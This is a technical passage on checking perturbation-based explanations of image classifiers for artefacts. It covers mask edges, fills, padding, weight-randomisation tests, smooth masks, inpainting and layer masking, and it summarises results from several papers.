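Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for small sets of pixels that are enough for a confident prediction. Their method removes the pixels that seem to matter least, replaces them with the dataset's mean colour, and stops before the classifier's confidence drops below a threshold. InceptionV3 remained at least 90 per cent confident with, on average, 9.14 per cent of an ImageNet picture. In a sample of 1,000 pictures, these pixels were concentrated near the edges. In one picture of a pizza, they lay mostly on the table and the rim of the plate.

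To check whether such pixels carry real information, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on pictures that kept only 10 per cent of their pixels. InceptionV3 reached 71.4 per cent accuracy, against about 77 per cent for the standard network on complete pictures. They take this as evidence of real patterns in the data, but mask-shape leakage could also explain the result. A network that had seen the whole picture chose the pixels, so their positions could encode its prediction, as in the digit experiment by Jethani and colleagues.

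One of Carter and colleagues' other results was an artefact. On the small CIFAR-10 images, the pixels selected for one network were concentrated along the bottom of the frame. They traced this to how the search broke ties between equally unimportant pixels.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, searched for sufficient pixels with a different method, a program called ReX. It divides the picture into four parts, tests combinations of them, and splits the useful parts further. By default, it repeats this from 20 random partitions. Across 15 models, the resulting sets covered 5 to 25 per cent of the picture on average. Earlier studies of ReX reported that such sets almost always lie inside or overlap a hand-drawn outline of the object.

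InceptionV3 needed about 24 per cent of the picture here, although ReX requires only that the predicted class stay the same, even if confidence falls. The size and position of a sufficient set therefore depend heavily on the search. Such a set also leaves out evidence that the classifier could use. *What Pixels Are Enough?* describes a basket of strawberries in which one or a few berries are enough to preserve the prediction, and the rest stay unmarked.

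The frame can also affect a network through padding. A convolutional filter needs neighbouring values on every side, so most networks surround the picture, and the output of each later layer, with zeros. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, found that these zeros create lines of unusually high or low activity, which grow thicker and move inwards from layer to layer. In a network that detects traffic lights, these lines produced a blind spot where a clearly visible light scored only 7 per cent. The light scored high when they shifted the picture up or down.

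Padding can also be uneven. ResNet-50 halves the size of its input five times, and with the usual width of 224 pixels, its filters use the padding only on the left and top each time. A width of 225 makes the padding even, and retraining at that width raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65 to 76.01 per cent. Alsallakh and colleagues expect ImageNet classifiers to be less sensitive to the frame than detectors of small objects, because the main object is rarely near it.

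Two recent papers report related problems. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) found a group of units that responded strongly to every stimulus and traced the group to padding at the edges of the network's feature maps. Sampling only the central regions removed the group, but the paper kept these units in its analysis because they are part of the network's normal operation. *Finding the Reflection Point* (2025) dealt with mirrored strips that dataset makers had added around photographs. Cropping off the strips improved the results of OWLv2, a detector that takes text queries, because it no longer misread distorted mirror images of people.

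Padding inside a network affects its prediction for the unaltered image, so an explanation that marks the image border for this reason is correct. The marked border would be an artefact only if its importance came from the fill used to hide segments or from the way the image was divided into segments.

### Changing the fill

The most direct test is to repeat the explanation with another fill, as Jain and colleagues did when they ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight colours. If the scores change by more than they vary between runs with the same fill, they depend on the fill. The test does not show which fill is right or whether an artefact caused the change.

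A useful first step is to cover something known to be irrelevant. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) did this with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. All the models did better when white replaced everything except the region relevant to the question. White areas therefore do not seriously hinder these models, although the benefit of removing distractions could hide a small disturbance from the white itself.

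A stricter version of the test can be based on the matched comparison of Xiao and colleagues. In the bird example, black fill on an empty patch of sky lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.60. One can instead replace the patch with background from other bird photographs, then with background from photographs of other classes. If the average score is 0.78 in the first case and 0.74 in the second, only 0.04 of the drop depends on the class of the background. Both sets of images contain seams, so much of the seams' effect cancels in the difference between the averages. The match is imperfect because a patch of kitchen will usually contrast more with the surrounding sky than another patch of sky does.

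This comparison can miss evidence that both kinds of replacement destroy, such as the continuation of the wing's outline. A small difference therefore suggests that the classifier doesn't rely on the type of background, but it could still rely on the outline.

### Shifting or redrawing the partition

Moving the segment boundaries tests whether a score depends on the pixels themselves or on how the explanation grouped them. With square segments, shifting the whole grid is a cleaner test than resizing the squares, because each removed square keeps the same area and edge length except where the image border cuts it off.

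The expected effect is easy to calculate for occlusion. Suppose that all the evidence lies on a vertical contour, that covering any part of it lowers the score by $D$, and that the fill causes no other change. If the grid has squares of side $s$ and a random offset, a pixel at distance $d$ from the contour shares a square with it with probability $1 - d/s$. Its average attribution is therefore

$$\bar{A}(d) = D\left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right) \quad \text{for } d < s,$$

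and zero further away. With squares 32 pixels wide, a patch of sky 8 pixels from the wing gets three quarters of $D$ without contributing anything. With 16-pixel squares, it gets half.

If a band of importance narrows in proportion to the segments, it is at least partly a product of the partition. The peak at its centre can still reflect evidence the classifier uses. Importance that extends beyond the object by much more than the width of a segment needs another explanation, such as the fill or the classifier's use of the background.

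Superpixels cannot be shifted in the same way, but one can change their number or rerun the algorithm on a slightly altered picture. This test is less controlled because the segments' size and outline also change. Stable scores across many partitions do not rule out an effect of the fill, because every run uses the same fill. Averaging over partitions also blurs evidence that is smaller than a segment.

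### Randomising the weights

Some explanations look convincing because they reproduce the edges in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, working back from the last layer to the first. At each stage, they compared the explanation with the original. If an explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network has learned.

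The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so both methods passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using any classifier.

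An untrained network can produce an edge map, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a row of pixels has brightnesses 200, 200, 200, 40, 40 and 40, where sky meets a wing. An arbitrary filter multiplies the left pixel of each neighbouring pair by −1 and the right one by 2, and the network adds up the positive results. The filter gives 200 on the sky, 40 on the wing and −120 where they meet, so the sum leaves out only the pair at the contour. The gradient of the sum is therefore 1 for pixels inside the flat areas, but 2 for the last sky pixel and −1 for the first wing pixel, which makes the contour stand out. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for a single layer with a 3 by 3 filter and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

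With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers of InceptionV3 were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. But when the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture shows through even if the gradients are random.

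Brocki and colleagues got better agreement with the marked anatomy in chest scans by ignoring the signs of the scores. Only the size of a score, not its sign, can survive randomisation, so some of their improvement may reflect the structure of the scan instead of evidence the classifier uses. Repeating their comparison with a randomised network would show how much.

In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures with randomly reassigned labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned no general connection between the digit's shape and its label.

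If an explanation method fails either test, that is a good reason not to use it to find out what a classifier has learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that passing is only a minimum requirement. Randomising the weights destroys the network's use of real evidence, but it also changes the network's learned reactions to black patches and mask edges. An attribution caused entirely by missingness bias could therefore change as much as a correct one.

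The test's result also depends on how similarity is measured. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to its own transformer and found that explanations from before and after randomisation were more similar by Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, than by rank correlation.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or other segment-based methods. In these methods, the partition usually depends only on the picture, so the coloured regions keep the same outlines when the weights change. If the display stretches every map to the same colour range, it can also make the tiny scores of a randomised network look as strong as the original ones. Comparing the segments' numerical scores is therefore better than comparing the displayed maps.

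### Counting the edges that an explanation adds

The hallucination score measures how many new edges an explanation contains. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, define it as

$$\text{HS} = \frac{\#\big(\text{Edges}(\text{explanation}) \setminus \text{Edges}(\text{image})\big)}{\#\text{Edges}(\text{image})}.$$

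An edge detector marks the edge pixels in the original photograph and in the explanation, which is the picture that remains after masking. The score is the number of edge pixels found only in the explanation, divided by the number in the original. If the original has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation has 300 new ones, the score is 0.15. In a plainer photograph with 500 edge pixels, the same 300 would give a score of 0.6.

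Kolek and colleagues developed the score for methods that explain a prediction by searching for a small part of the picture that preserves it. If the search can adjust every pixel separately, it may create a pattern that was not in the original picture. In one of their examples, a mask for a photograph of a barn produced the outline of an artificial barn. The classifier's confidence in such a masked picture does not show that it used the same pixels in the original. The same caution applies to the scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues found near the frame.

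Kolek and colleagues' own method, ShearletX, represents the image as a sum of shearlets, small wave patterns that differ in position, size and orientation. It masks the shearlets' coefficients rather than the pixels, multiplying each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1. It searches for multipliers that keep the class probability high while retaining few coefficients and little overall brightness. During the search, random noise replaces the suppressed part of each coefficient, but the final explanation leaves out the noise.

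They prove that this final step adds no edges to an idealised continuous picture. Let $\hat{x}$ be the picture after masking the shearlet coefficients of $x$, and let $\text{WF}$ be the wavefront set, which contains the position and direction of every edge. Then

$$\text{WF}(\hat{x}) \subseteq \text{WF}(x).$$

The proof relies on how fast the coefficients shrink as the shearlets get smaller. Where the picture has no edge in a given direction, they shrink faster than any power of the shearlet's size. Multiplying them by numbers between 0 and 1 cannot make them shrink more slowly, so no edge can appear there.

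The theorem does not cover the noisy pictures that the classifier receives during the search. ShearletX can therefore produce an explanation without new edges even if the classifier reacted to edges in the noise. The theorem also holds only approximately for real pictures, because they consist of separate pixels.

Kolek and colleagues tested this in practice by explaining a ResNet-18's predictions for 500 random ImageNet pictures. Unconstrained pixel masks had extremely high hallucination scores. Very smooth pixel masks scored close to zero, and ShearletX scored moderately higher on average, but far below the unconstrained masks. They found that a score of around 0.01 corresponds to very few visible artificial edges.

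They also compared how much class probability each explanation retained relative to how much image information it kept. ShearletX did better than smooth masks on all three versions of this measure. On one version, however, the unconstrained masks did best, which shows how an explanation can score well by adding evidence that was not in the image.

The hallucination score can also be computed for the altered copies that LIME and occlusion send to the classifier. A high value means the copies contain many new edges, but the classifier may ignore them. A low value does not rule out leakage or an unfair division of credit between segments. Deleting the whole picture would give a perfect score of zero, because it adds no edges.

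### Planting a known cue

Researchers can also train a classifier to use a cue they choose, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with snow behind wolves and Yang and colleagues did with faint patterns. To test contours, one could add a thin coloured outline to every object of one class and train the classifier on these images. A good explanation should then mark the outline.

The classifier may fail to learn the cue. *On the Blindspots of Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes signals that reveal the right answer but that convolutional networks can miss, for example because the networks average over many pixels or concentrate on local patterns. Researchers therefore need to confirm that removing the cue from test pictures lowers accuracy before they blame the explanation for overlooking it.

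As a control, a second classifier can be trained with the same outline on random objects of every class, so that the outline is unrelated to the class. If the explanation marks the outline equally strongly for both classifiers on the same picture, the marking probably comes from the picture's edges or the fill. If it marks the outline only for the first classifier, the explanation method can distinguish a useful contour from an irrelevant one in this setting.

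Xiao and colleagues trained a network that can serve as a control for backgrounds. Its training images showed objects on random backgrounds, so the background carried no information about the class. The network reached only 15 per cent accuracy on backgrounds alone, slightly above guessing, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 percentage points across five test sets that contained the original objects. An explanation that attributes this network's predictions largely to the background would be suspect.

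As with the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, success does not carry over to the original classifier, which may use fainter or more spread-out evidence and react differently to the fill.

### Plotting attribution against distance from the contour

A single heatmap rarely shows whether importance consistently follows an object's outline. A distance plot combines many images by plotting attribution against each pixel's signed distance to the outline, which is zero on the outline, negative inside the object and positive outside it. Each fill or partition is plotted separately.

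Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, used such plots to study flood maps made from satellite radar images, where smooth water usually looks dark. They trained a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel instead of the whole image, to separate water from background. The dataset had about 450 images of 512 by 512 pixels from eleven floods.

They altered one patch at a time and measured the change in the predicted probability of water. If $A$ is the area that the network originally labelled as water and $P_i$ is the altered patch, the patch's relevance is

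$$r_i = \frac{1}{|A \setminus P_i|}\sum_{u \in A \setminus P_i}\big(y_u(x) - y_u(\hat{x}_i)\big),$$

where $y_u$ is the probability of water at pixel $u$, $x$ is the original image and $\hat{x}_i$ is the altered one. The sum leaves out the patch itself, where the largest changes would occur, so the score measures the patch's influence on the rest of the water.

Schlegel and Hänsch compared five fills in patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They also sorted the images into five groups by the amount and shape of the water and the pattern of relevance. The last column shows the deletion test, where an early drop in the quality of the water map suggests a good ranking.

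| Fill | Where relevance was concentrated | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value in the channel | Background, with lower scores in water | Late drop in every group |
| Mean of the background | Interior of the water or background; the sign varied between groups | Early drop in two groups, late in three |
| Random constant based on nearby pixels | Similar to the background mean, but more scattered | Similar to the background mean |
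| Patch from another image | Similar to the background mean, with a stronger contrast between water and land | Similar to the background mean |
| The patch's own pixels, shuffled | Shorelines, narrow rivers and small patches of water | Early drop in three groups, late in two |

The lowest value made background patches seem important because it looks like water, so putting it on land inserted a false dark area next to real background. The background mean turned water into something like land. In images with a lot of water, it gave the water sometimes positive and sometimes negative relevance. The random constants and the patches from other images gave similar results on average, probably because most of the dataset is background.

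Shuffling pixels moved the relevance to the shoreline. Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that the network depends strongly on continuous boundaries between land and water. That is plausible for a network trained to draw those boundaries, but shuffling would give them more relevance in any case. It changes nothing in a perfectly uniform patch, but scatters dark and bright pixels at random in a patch that is half water and half land. If a straight shoreline runs through the middle of a 32 by 32 pixel patch, 32 pairs of neighbouring pixels differ in brightness before shuffling and about 990 do afterwards. The peak at the shoreline may therefore come from the loss of the boundary, the new noise or both.

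The deletion test did not clearly separate artefacts from evidence the classifier really used. Shuffling did well in images with small, fragmented areas of water, but Schlegel and Hänsch warn that this agreement may be a coincidence. The shuffled patches scored highly because they contained boundaries, and removing those patches also removed most of the water. The test also depended on the fill. In early trials, the network mistook patches of random noise for water, so Schlegel and Hänsch replaced water with the mean of the background and background with the mean of the water.

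They also varied the shape and size of the patches, using squares of 8, 32 and 128 pixels and SLIC superpixels of similar sizes. Smaller patches had lower scores because each changed less of the image. A large square over a narrow river mixed the effects of water and land, while superpixels that followed the river separated them better.

Unlike this network, an image classifier returns one score for the whole picture, so the score includes the effect of covering the object itself. A classifier also does not have to locate the object's boundary, so there is no reason to expect the same peak there. The plot can still be used for a classifier, and the finding that the fill alone can move importance from the interior to the boundary or the background still applies. Because a classifier does not outline the object, the distances must come from outlines drawn by people or by a separate segmentation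 network. An error of a few pixels in those outlines will blur a narrow peak.

The plot is most informative when the output of an edge detector and the attributions for a randomised network are shown on the same axes as controls. Both may peak at the contour without any learned evidence. If the original classifier's attributions have the same peak, the plot gives no reason to believe that the classifier uses the contour. A clearly higher peak that persists across several fills that hide the contour is better evidence that it does. A second plot against distance from the frame can reveal padding effects, which a plot around the object would mix with the rest of the background.

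### An order for the tests

It makes sense to begin with tests that need no new training and that can rule out an explanation early.

1. **Repeat the explanation with different random seeds.** The variation between runs sets the minimum size for any difference in the later tests. If the importance near the contour is no larger than this variation, more samples are needed before anything else.
2. **Randomise the weights and compare the result with an edge map.** If the scores stay much the same, stop using the method for this purpose.
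3. **Inspect the altered copies.** Count the added edges, look for recognisable outlines, and check whether the classifier predicts unrelated classes such as "maze". This helps to choose fills for the next step.
4. **Change the fill but keep the partition.** Include at least one fill that blends in and one that reliably hides the evidence. If the importance disappears only with the fill that blends in, check whether that fill left the evidence visible.
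5. **Keep one fill and move the partition.** Shift the grid first, then change the size of the segments. A band that narrows with the segments is too wide to show where the evidence lies.
6. **Make the distance plot for many pictures.** Use the fills and partitions from the previous two steps, so that an effect of the procedure is not mistaken for a general habit of the classifier.
7. **Change the suspected evidence directly.** For a background, compare replacements from the same class with replacements from other classes. For a contour, alter its shape while keeping the colours and the length of any seams as similar as possible. If the class score responds, the classifier probably uses that evidence, even if the original explanation exaggerated its importance.
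8. **Train classifiers with planted cues if the results still conflict.** This takes the most work and tests the explanation method more than the original classifier, but it can show which of two conflicting methods is able to find evidence at a boundary.

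## Can regions be removed without creating edges?

If a mask edge is responsible for part of a score, an explanation method can weaken the edge by fading the fill in gradually, generating a fill that continues the surroundings, or keeping the removed pixels out of the network's calculations. However, fading leaves some evidence in place, a generated fill can add evidence, and changing the calculations requires access to the network's layers.

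### Smooth masks

Smooth masks became popular after sharp ones produced misleading explanations. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for the smallest area whose removal makes the class score drop sharply. Their mask gives every pixel a value between 0 (replace it) and 1 (keep it), and the search adjusts all the values together. The search tended to find patterns that disrupted the network instead of the evidence the network used. The mask that stopped GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, from recognising a cup had fine swirls along the cup's rim. In another picture, the mask added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting a pole.

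Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, found a mask that stopped a classifier from recognising a tabby cat, even though its changes to the image were almost invisible. They argue that every way of removing evidence also introduces new evidence. For example, a green fill may suggest grass and so raise the score for "giraffe".

Both teams added a penalty for abrupt changes in the mask, known as a total-variation penalty. Fong and Vedaldi's version is

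$$\lambda_2 \sum_{u} \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta \quad \text{with } \beta = 3,$$

where $\nabla m(u)$ contains the differences between the mask value at $u$ and its neighbours. The cube makes gradual changes cheap. A single step from 1 to 0 costs $1^3 = 1$, while ten steps of 0.1 cost only $10 \times 0.1^3 = 0.01$. Dabkowski and Gal square the differences, so the same ten steps cost 0.1. Without any power, both transitions would cost 1, and the penalty would limit the length of the edge but not its sharpness.

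Fong and Vedaldi also compute the mask on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values, enlarge it eightfold and blur it. They shift the picture at random by up to three pixels during the search, so that patterns that depend on exact positions stop working.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) criticises this approach for adding up the class score, the mask's area and its smoothness, which have no common unit. Different weights on these terms produce different masks, with no clear way to compare them. The paper instead fixes the area, for instance at 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the picture, and searches the sufficiently smooth masks of that area for the one that gives the highest class score when the rest of the picture is blurred. An extremal perturbation is the smallest such mask that reaches a chosen score, by default the score of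 the original picture.

They make the masks smooth with an operation called max-convolution:

$$m(u) = \max_v \; k(u-v)\,\bar{m}(v).$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is a rough mask and $k$ is a bump with a height of 1 at its centre. The operation places a bump on every kept pixel and takes the highest value at each position. If the rough mask is 0, 1, 0 and the bump is 0.5, 1, 0.5, the result is 0.5, 1, 0.5, so the kept pixel stays fully visible. Ordinary smoothing would give 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, leaving that pixel only half visible. Fong and colleagues prove that the final mask never changes faster than the bump. If the bump falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 20 pixels, neighbouring mask values differ by at most 0.05.

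In one example, keeping about 15 per cent of a picture of a porcupine produced a higher score than the complete picture. The rest of the picture may have contained distracting evidence, but the blur itself may also have raised the score, and using a smooth mask does not distinguish between these explanations.

### How smooth is smooth enough?

Smoothing a mask makes it less precise at the contour, where many of the disputed scores lie. Suppose a bird's leg is 6 pixels wide and the mask is averaged over 20 pixels to soften its edge. The leg is then at most 30 per cent removed, because no more than 6 of the 20 values in each average fall on it. To remove the leg completely, the mask would have to be wide enough to also fade the sky up to 20 pixels away on either side. A drop in the score could then come from removing the leg or from fading its surroundings. Dabkowski and Gal also complain that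 the large penalties needed to suppress misleading patterns leave masks blurry and imprecise.

There is also no rule for choosing the amount of smoothing in advance. Fixing the area removes two weights from the search, but the user still has to choose the width of the bump and the strength of the blur. The right width depends on the network, since filters that compare distant pixels still respond to a gradual fade. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, describe the search for a mask as ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes to the problem can greatly change the solution. They replace the single mask with a sequence that covers a steadily growing area, but they still smooth the sequence between steps. Without this smoothing, their search reached near-perfect scores, so a good score does not show that a mask is smooth enough. A reasonable precaution is to repeat the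 explanation with several widths and rely only on the regions that remain important.

Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to draw the masks, which avoids a separate search for each picture. They used 250,000 pictures and chose the fill at random, with blur half of the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the network could not adapt to one fill. The resulting masks are sharp, and the network can process more than a hundred pictures per second. However, it must be retrained for each classifier, and a sharp mask in the shape of an object brings back the silhouette problem.

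Smoothing does not require a search. RISE uses smooth random masks, and *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) tests soft edges with a range of segmentation and sampling methods.

### Blurring the removed region

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The blurred region roughly keeps its colours, so it usually contrasts less with its neighbours than a black or grey patch does. But blur also removes less information, because it erases fine texture and leaves large shapes and colours. Dabkowski and Gal warn that a blurred seashore or mountain may remain recognisable.

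Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much evidence different fills leave behind. They used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, then filled the outlined area in four ways. The table shows how often InceptionV3 still predicted the correct class.

| | Original | Blur | Grey | Inpainting | Noise |
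|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 92.3 | 26.4 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 4.4 |

The network was right about twice as often with blur as with grey. Even when Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire pictures, the network gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32 over 2,000 images, compared with 0.001 for guessing. This affects any explanation that treats the blurred picture as empty. If the original scores 0.90 and the blurred version 0.32, the Shapley values add up to only 0.58 and don't account for the evidence that survived the blur.

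The fill with the lowest accuracy in the table is not necessarily the best. Blur, grey and noise all left the bird's outline visible. Noise may have lowered accuracy to 4.4 per cent by disturbing the network as well as hiding the bird. Some correct answers after inpainting may be legitimate, because a habitat can suggest a species.

### Inpainting

If inpainting works well, it fills the removed region without leaving a foreign colour or a visible outline. Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainting network called DeepFill to several explanation methods, including LIME, and named the LIME version LIME-G.

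One of their examples shows why inpainting could help. A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a freight car with a probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.003 when LIME greyed out parts of the background but left the car in place, and it fell much less when DeepFill inpainted the same parts. Across their experiments, the versions with inpainting were at least as accurate as the originals and less sensitive to their settings.

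DeepFill took 0.2 seconds per picture on a GPU and 1.5 seconds on a CPU. At those speeds, filling in LIME's 1,000 copies would take more than three minutes on a GPU or 25 minutes on a CPU, excluding the classifier's scoring time.

A more serious problem is that the fill can restore the evidence it was meant to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that an inpainting model may replace a dog's missing snout with another snout, because that is the most likely completion. When Agarwal and Nguyen instead removed the backgrounds from 50 bird photographs, DeepFill filled the space with feathers and beaks copied from the birds. In LIME's random copies, removing the background could therefore raise the score for "bird", and the surrogate model would give the background too low a weight, or even a negative one.

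#### Expanding the mask

Such reconstruction is more likely when a segment boundary misses the object's outline by a few pixels. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) show this in *Inpainting Insights* with LILI, a version of LIME that keeps the quickshift segments but fills them with LaMa, a newer inpainting model. In a photograph of three rose hips, the removed segments left thin strips of the fruit uncovered. LaMa used the strips to rebuild the rose hips, and the classifier's confidence stayed high.

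Their solution is to expand the removed area before inpainting:

1. Trace the contour of each segment.
2. Add every pixel in a square reaching $m$ pixels from each point of the contour.
3. For each random copy, combine the expanded masks of all the segments to be removed.
4. Let LaMa fill the combined area, using only the pixels outside it.

With $m = 8$, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background and the class score dropped sharply. For another photograph, with the class "band-aid", Lindl and colleagues tried eight fixed fills, including black, the segment's mean colour, the mean colour of its neighbours and median colours from the image border. None of these made the plaster the most important segment, but LILI did.

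Expansion also hides much more of the picture in LIME's random copies. Suppose the segments were squares 29 pixels wide, so that about sixty filled a picture 224 pixels wide. With $m = 8$, a pixel in the middle of a segment stays visible if LIME keeps that segment, which has a probability of 1/2. A pixel near one side stays visible only if LIME also keeps the neighbouring segment, so the probability falls to 1/4. Near a corner, LIME must keep four segments, and the probability is 1/16. On average, about 24 per cent of the picture remains visible, compared with 50 per cent without expansion. The surrogate model also counts a segment as present when its removed neighbours have covered most of it, so some of the segment's credit goes to those neighbours.

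Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that InceptionV3 computes for two sets of pictures. Lower values mean greater similarity. They compared 10,000 photographs with five altered copies of each, and the distance was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for LIME with mean colours and 56.5 for LIME-G. These figures do not show how much evidence the methods removed. An inpainting model that restored every object perfectly would have a distance close to zero but be useless for an explanation. Similarly, LIME with mean colours may have scored better than LIME-G partly because it leaves more of the photograph recognisable.

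To judge the explanations themselves, Lindl and colleagues used a measure from Dabkowski and Gal. It finds the smallest rectangle around the highest-scoring segments, enlarges this crop to the classifier's input size and calculates

$$s = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p),$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the picture and $p$ is the class probability for the crop. A crop of a quarter of the picture with a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, while the whole picture with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and lower is better. Cropping needs no fill, so this test does not suffer from mask edges, although stretching the crop can distort the object. On 100 ImageNet pictures, LILI produced better explanations than LIME and LIME-G.

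Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa, although more realistic models exist, because diffusion models, which build a picture from noise in steps, would take too long to produce a thousand copies. Diffusion models do not reliably avoid edges either. Many work on a compressed version of the picture, and Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *PixPerfect* that this often causes colour shifts, mismatched textures and visible seams along the edited boundary.

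### Five fills compared

Blücher and colleagues compared fills with a reliability score that they call R-OMS (reference-out-of-model-scope). If $x^{(s)}$ is the picture with $s$ of its $n$ segments removed at random and $f_c$ is the probability of the class predicted for the original, the score is

$$\text{R-OMS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(x^{(s)})\big].$$

The score is high if the classifier still predicts the original class as segments are removed. Using the original class matters because a network can be very confident about a covered image for the wrong reason, for instance when it predicts "maze".

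The type of fill had the largest effect on this score. It also determined how the score changed with the segments, as the table shows. SAM is the network that outlines whole objects.

| Fill | With smaller segments | With SAM segments |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the dataset | Lower | Higher |
| Content from a random training photograph | Lower | Higher |
| One colour drawn from the same picture | Lower | Higher |
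| Simple inpainting from surrounding pixels | Higher | Lower |
| Inpainting with a diffusion model | Higher | Lower |

Small gaps are easier to inpaint because more of their surroundings remain. The diffusion model had the highest scores on both versions of ResNet-50. On a vision transformer, its effect on the class score and the network's internal features closely matched that of dropping tokens. Blücher and colleagues consider this match an argument for diffusion as a natural replacement, because the two techniques have nothing else in common.

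A high score does not prove that a fill is neutral. Restoring the original pixels would give the best score, so a model that rebuilds the removed object would also score well. Blücher and colleagues attribute the higher scores of simple fills on SAM segments to information that leaks through the outlines. A suitable fill should therefore score well when random segments are removed and also pass a second check, such as sharply lowering the class score when it covers the whole object.

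Deletion tests cannot easily show which fill is best, because each fill has an advantage when the test uses the same one. Blücher and colleagues calculated Shapley values with different fills and rated them by the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant segments first and one for removing the most relevant first. In a test with simple inpainting, Shapley values based on the same inpainting scored 0.47 and those based on mean colour scored 0.40. When the test used mean colour, the mean-colour values scored about 0.04 higher than the inpainting values.

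The area between the curves ranks attribution methods more consistently than either curve alone. Blücher and colleagues ranked several methods under 40 combinations of fill, number of segments and classifier. Removing the most relevant segments first produced 17 different rankings, removing the least relevant first produced 23, and the area between the curves produced only 7. Using this area to rate explanations reduces the need for a compute-intensive diffusion model to fill the removed segments.

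### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking changes the calculation in each layer so that a convolutional network computes its output from the kept pixels alone, without filling the removed regions with new content.

1. **Pad the mask edge.** Before each filter, layer masking sets the removed values to zero and then refills a strip along the edge. Each removed cell next to the kept area takes the average of its kept neighbours, so a cell with neighbours of 110, 120 and 130 becomes 120. The process repeats, moving outwards, until the strip is as wide as the filter.
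2. **Apply the filter.** Where it overlaps the mask edge, the filter now meets values similar to the kept ones and not an abrupt step to zero.
3. **Update the mask.** An output cell counts as kept if at least one of the inputs under the filter was kept. Throwing away all the mixed cells would make the visible area shrink from layer to layer. Where the network adds the outputs of two branches, a cell must count as kept in both.
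4. **Rescale the final average.** Near its end, the network averages each feature over all positions. Layer masking divides by the number of kept positions instead. If a feature adds up to 72 over 36 kept positions out of 49, the result is 2.0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.47.

Most of layer masking's benefit comes from the padding. In their removal experiment on ImageNet pictures, Balasubramanian and Feizi averaged the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve over three types of segment and several removal orders. Black fill scored 0.388, grey 0.440 and layer masking 0.560. With zeros in the padded strip, layer masking scored only 0.450, hardly better than grey. This is good evidence that the abrupt change in values at the mask edge causes much of the damage inside the network.

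Partial convolution, an alternative from inpainting, amplifies a filter's output where part of its input is missing. On random 16-pixel squares, it scored 0.192, compared with 0.577 for layer masking. Amplifying the outputs along the edge makes the artefact worse, and the network cannot learn to compensate without retraining.

Balasubramanian and Feizi then ran LIME on 512 pictures, each divided into about 200 segments, with 500 random copies per picture. They measured how well the explanations matched object outlines from the Pixel ImageNet dataset. The alignment score is the cosine similarity between LIME's coefficients and the amount of object in each segment, corrected so that random explanations score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. They also covered the 20 highest-ranked segments in grey and recorded the remaining accuracy, which should be low.

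| Segments | Alignment: black | Alignment: grey | Alignment: layer masking | Accuracy after removal: black | Accuracy after removal: grey | Accuracy after removal: layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.138 | 0.231 | 0.324 | 0.570 | 0.348 | 0.229 |
| 16-pixel squares | 0.020 | 0.078 | 0.250 | 0.701 | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| SLIC | 0.092 | 0.171 | 0.280 | 0.740 | 0.574 | 0.406 |

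Layer masking did best throughout. Its advantage was largest with square segments, where scattered fill looks most like a maze. The alignment score alone would be weak evidence, because it penalises explanations for marking background that the classifier uses. The removal test does not have this flaw. It also filled the removed regions with grey, which should have favoured explanations made with grey fill, but layer masking still did best.

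Layer masking may also help LIME's surrogate model, which assumes that the effects of segments add up. This is rarely true of a deep network. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared ResNet-50's features for a whole picture with the sum of its features for the separate 16-pixel squares. The cosine similarity was 0.65 with layer masking, 0.44 with grey and 0.38 with black.

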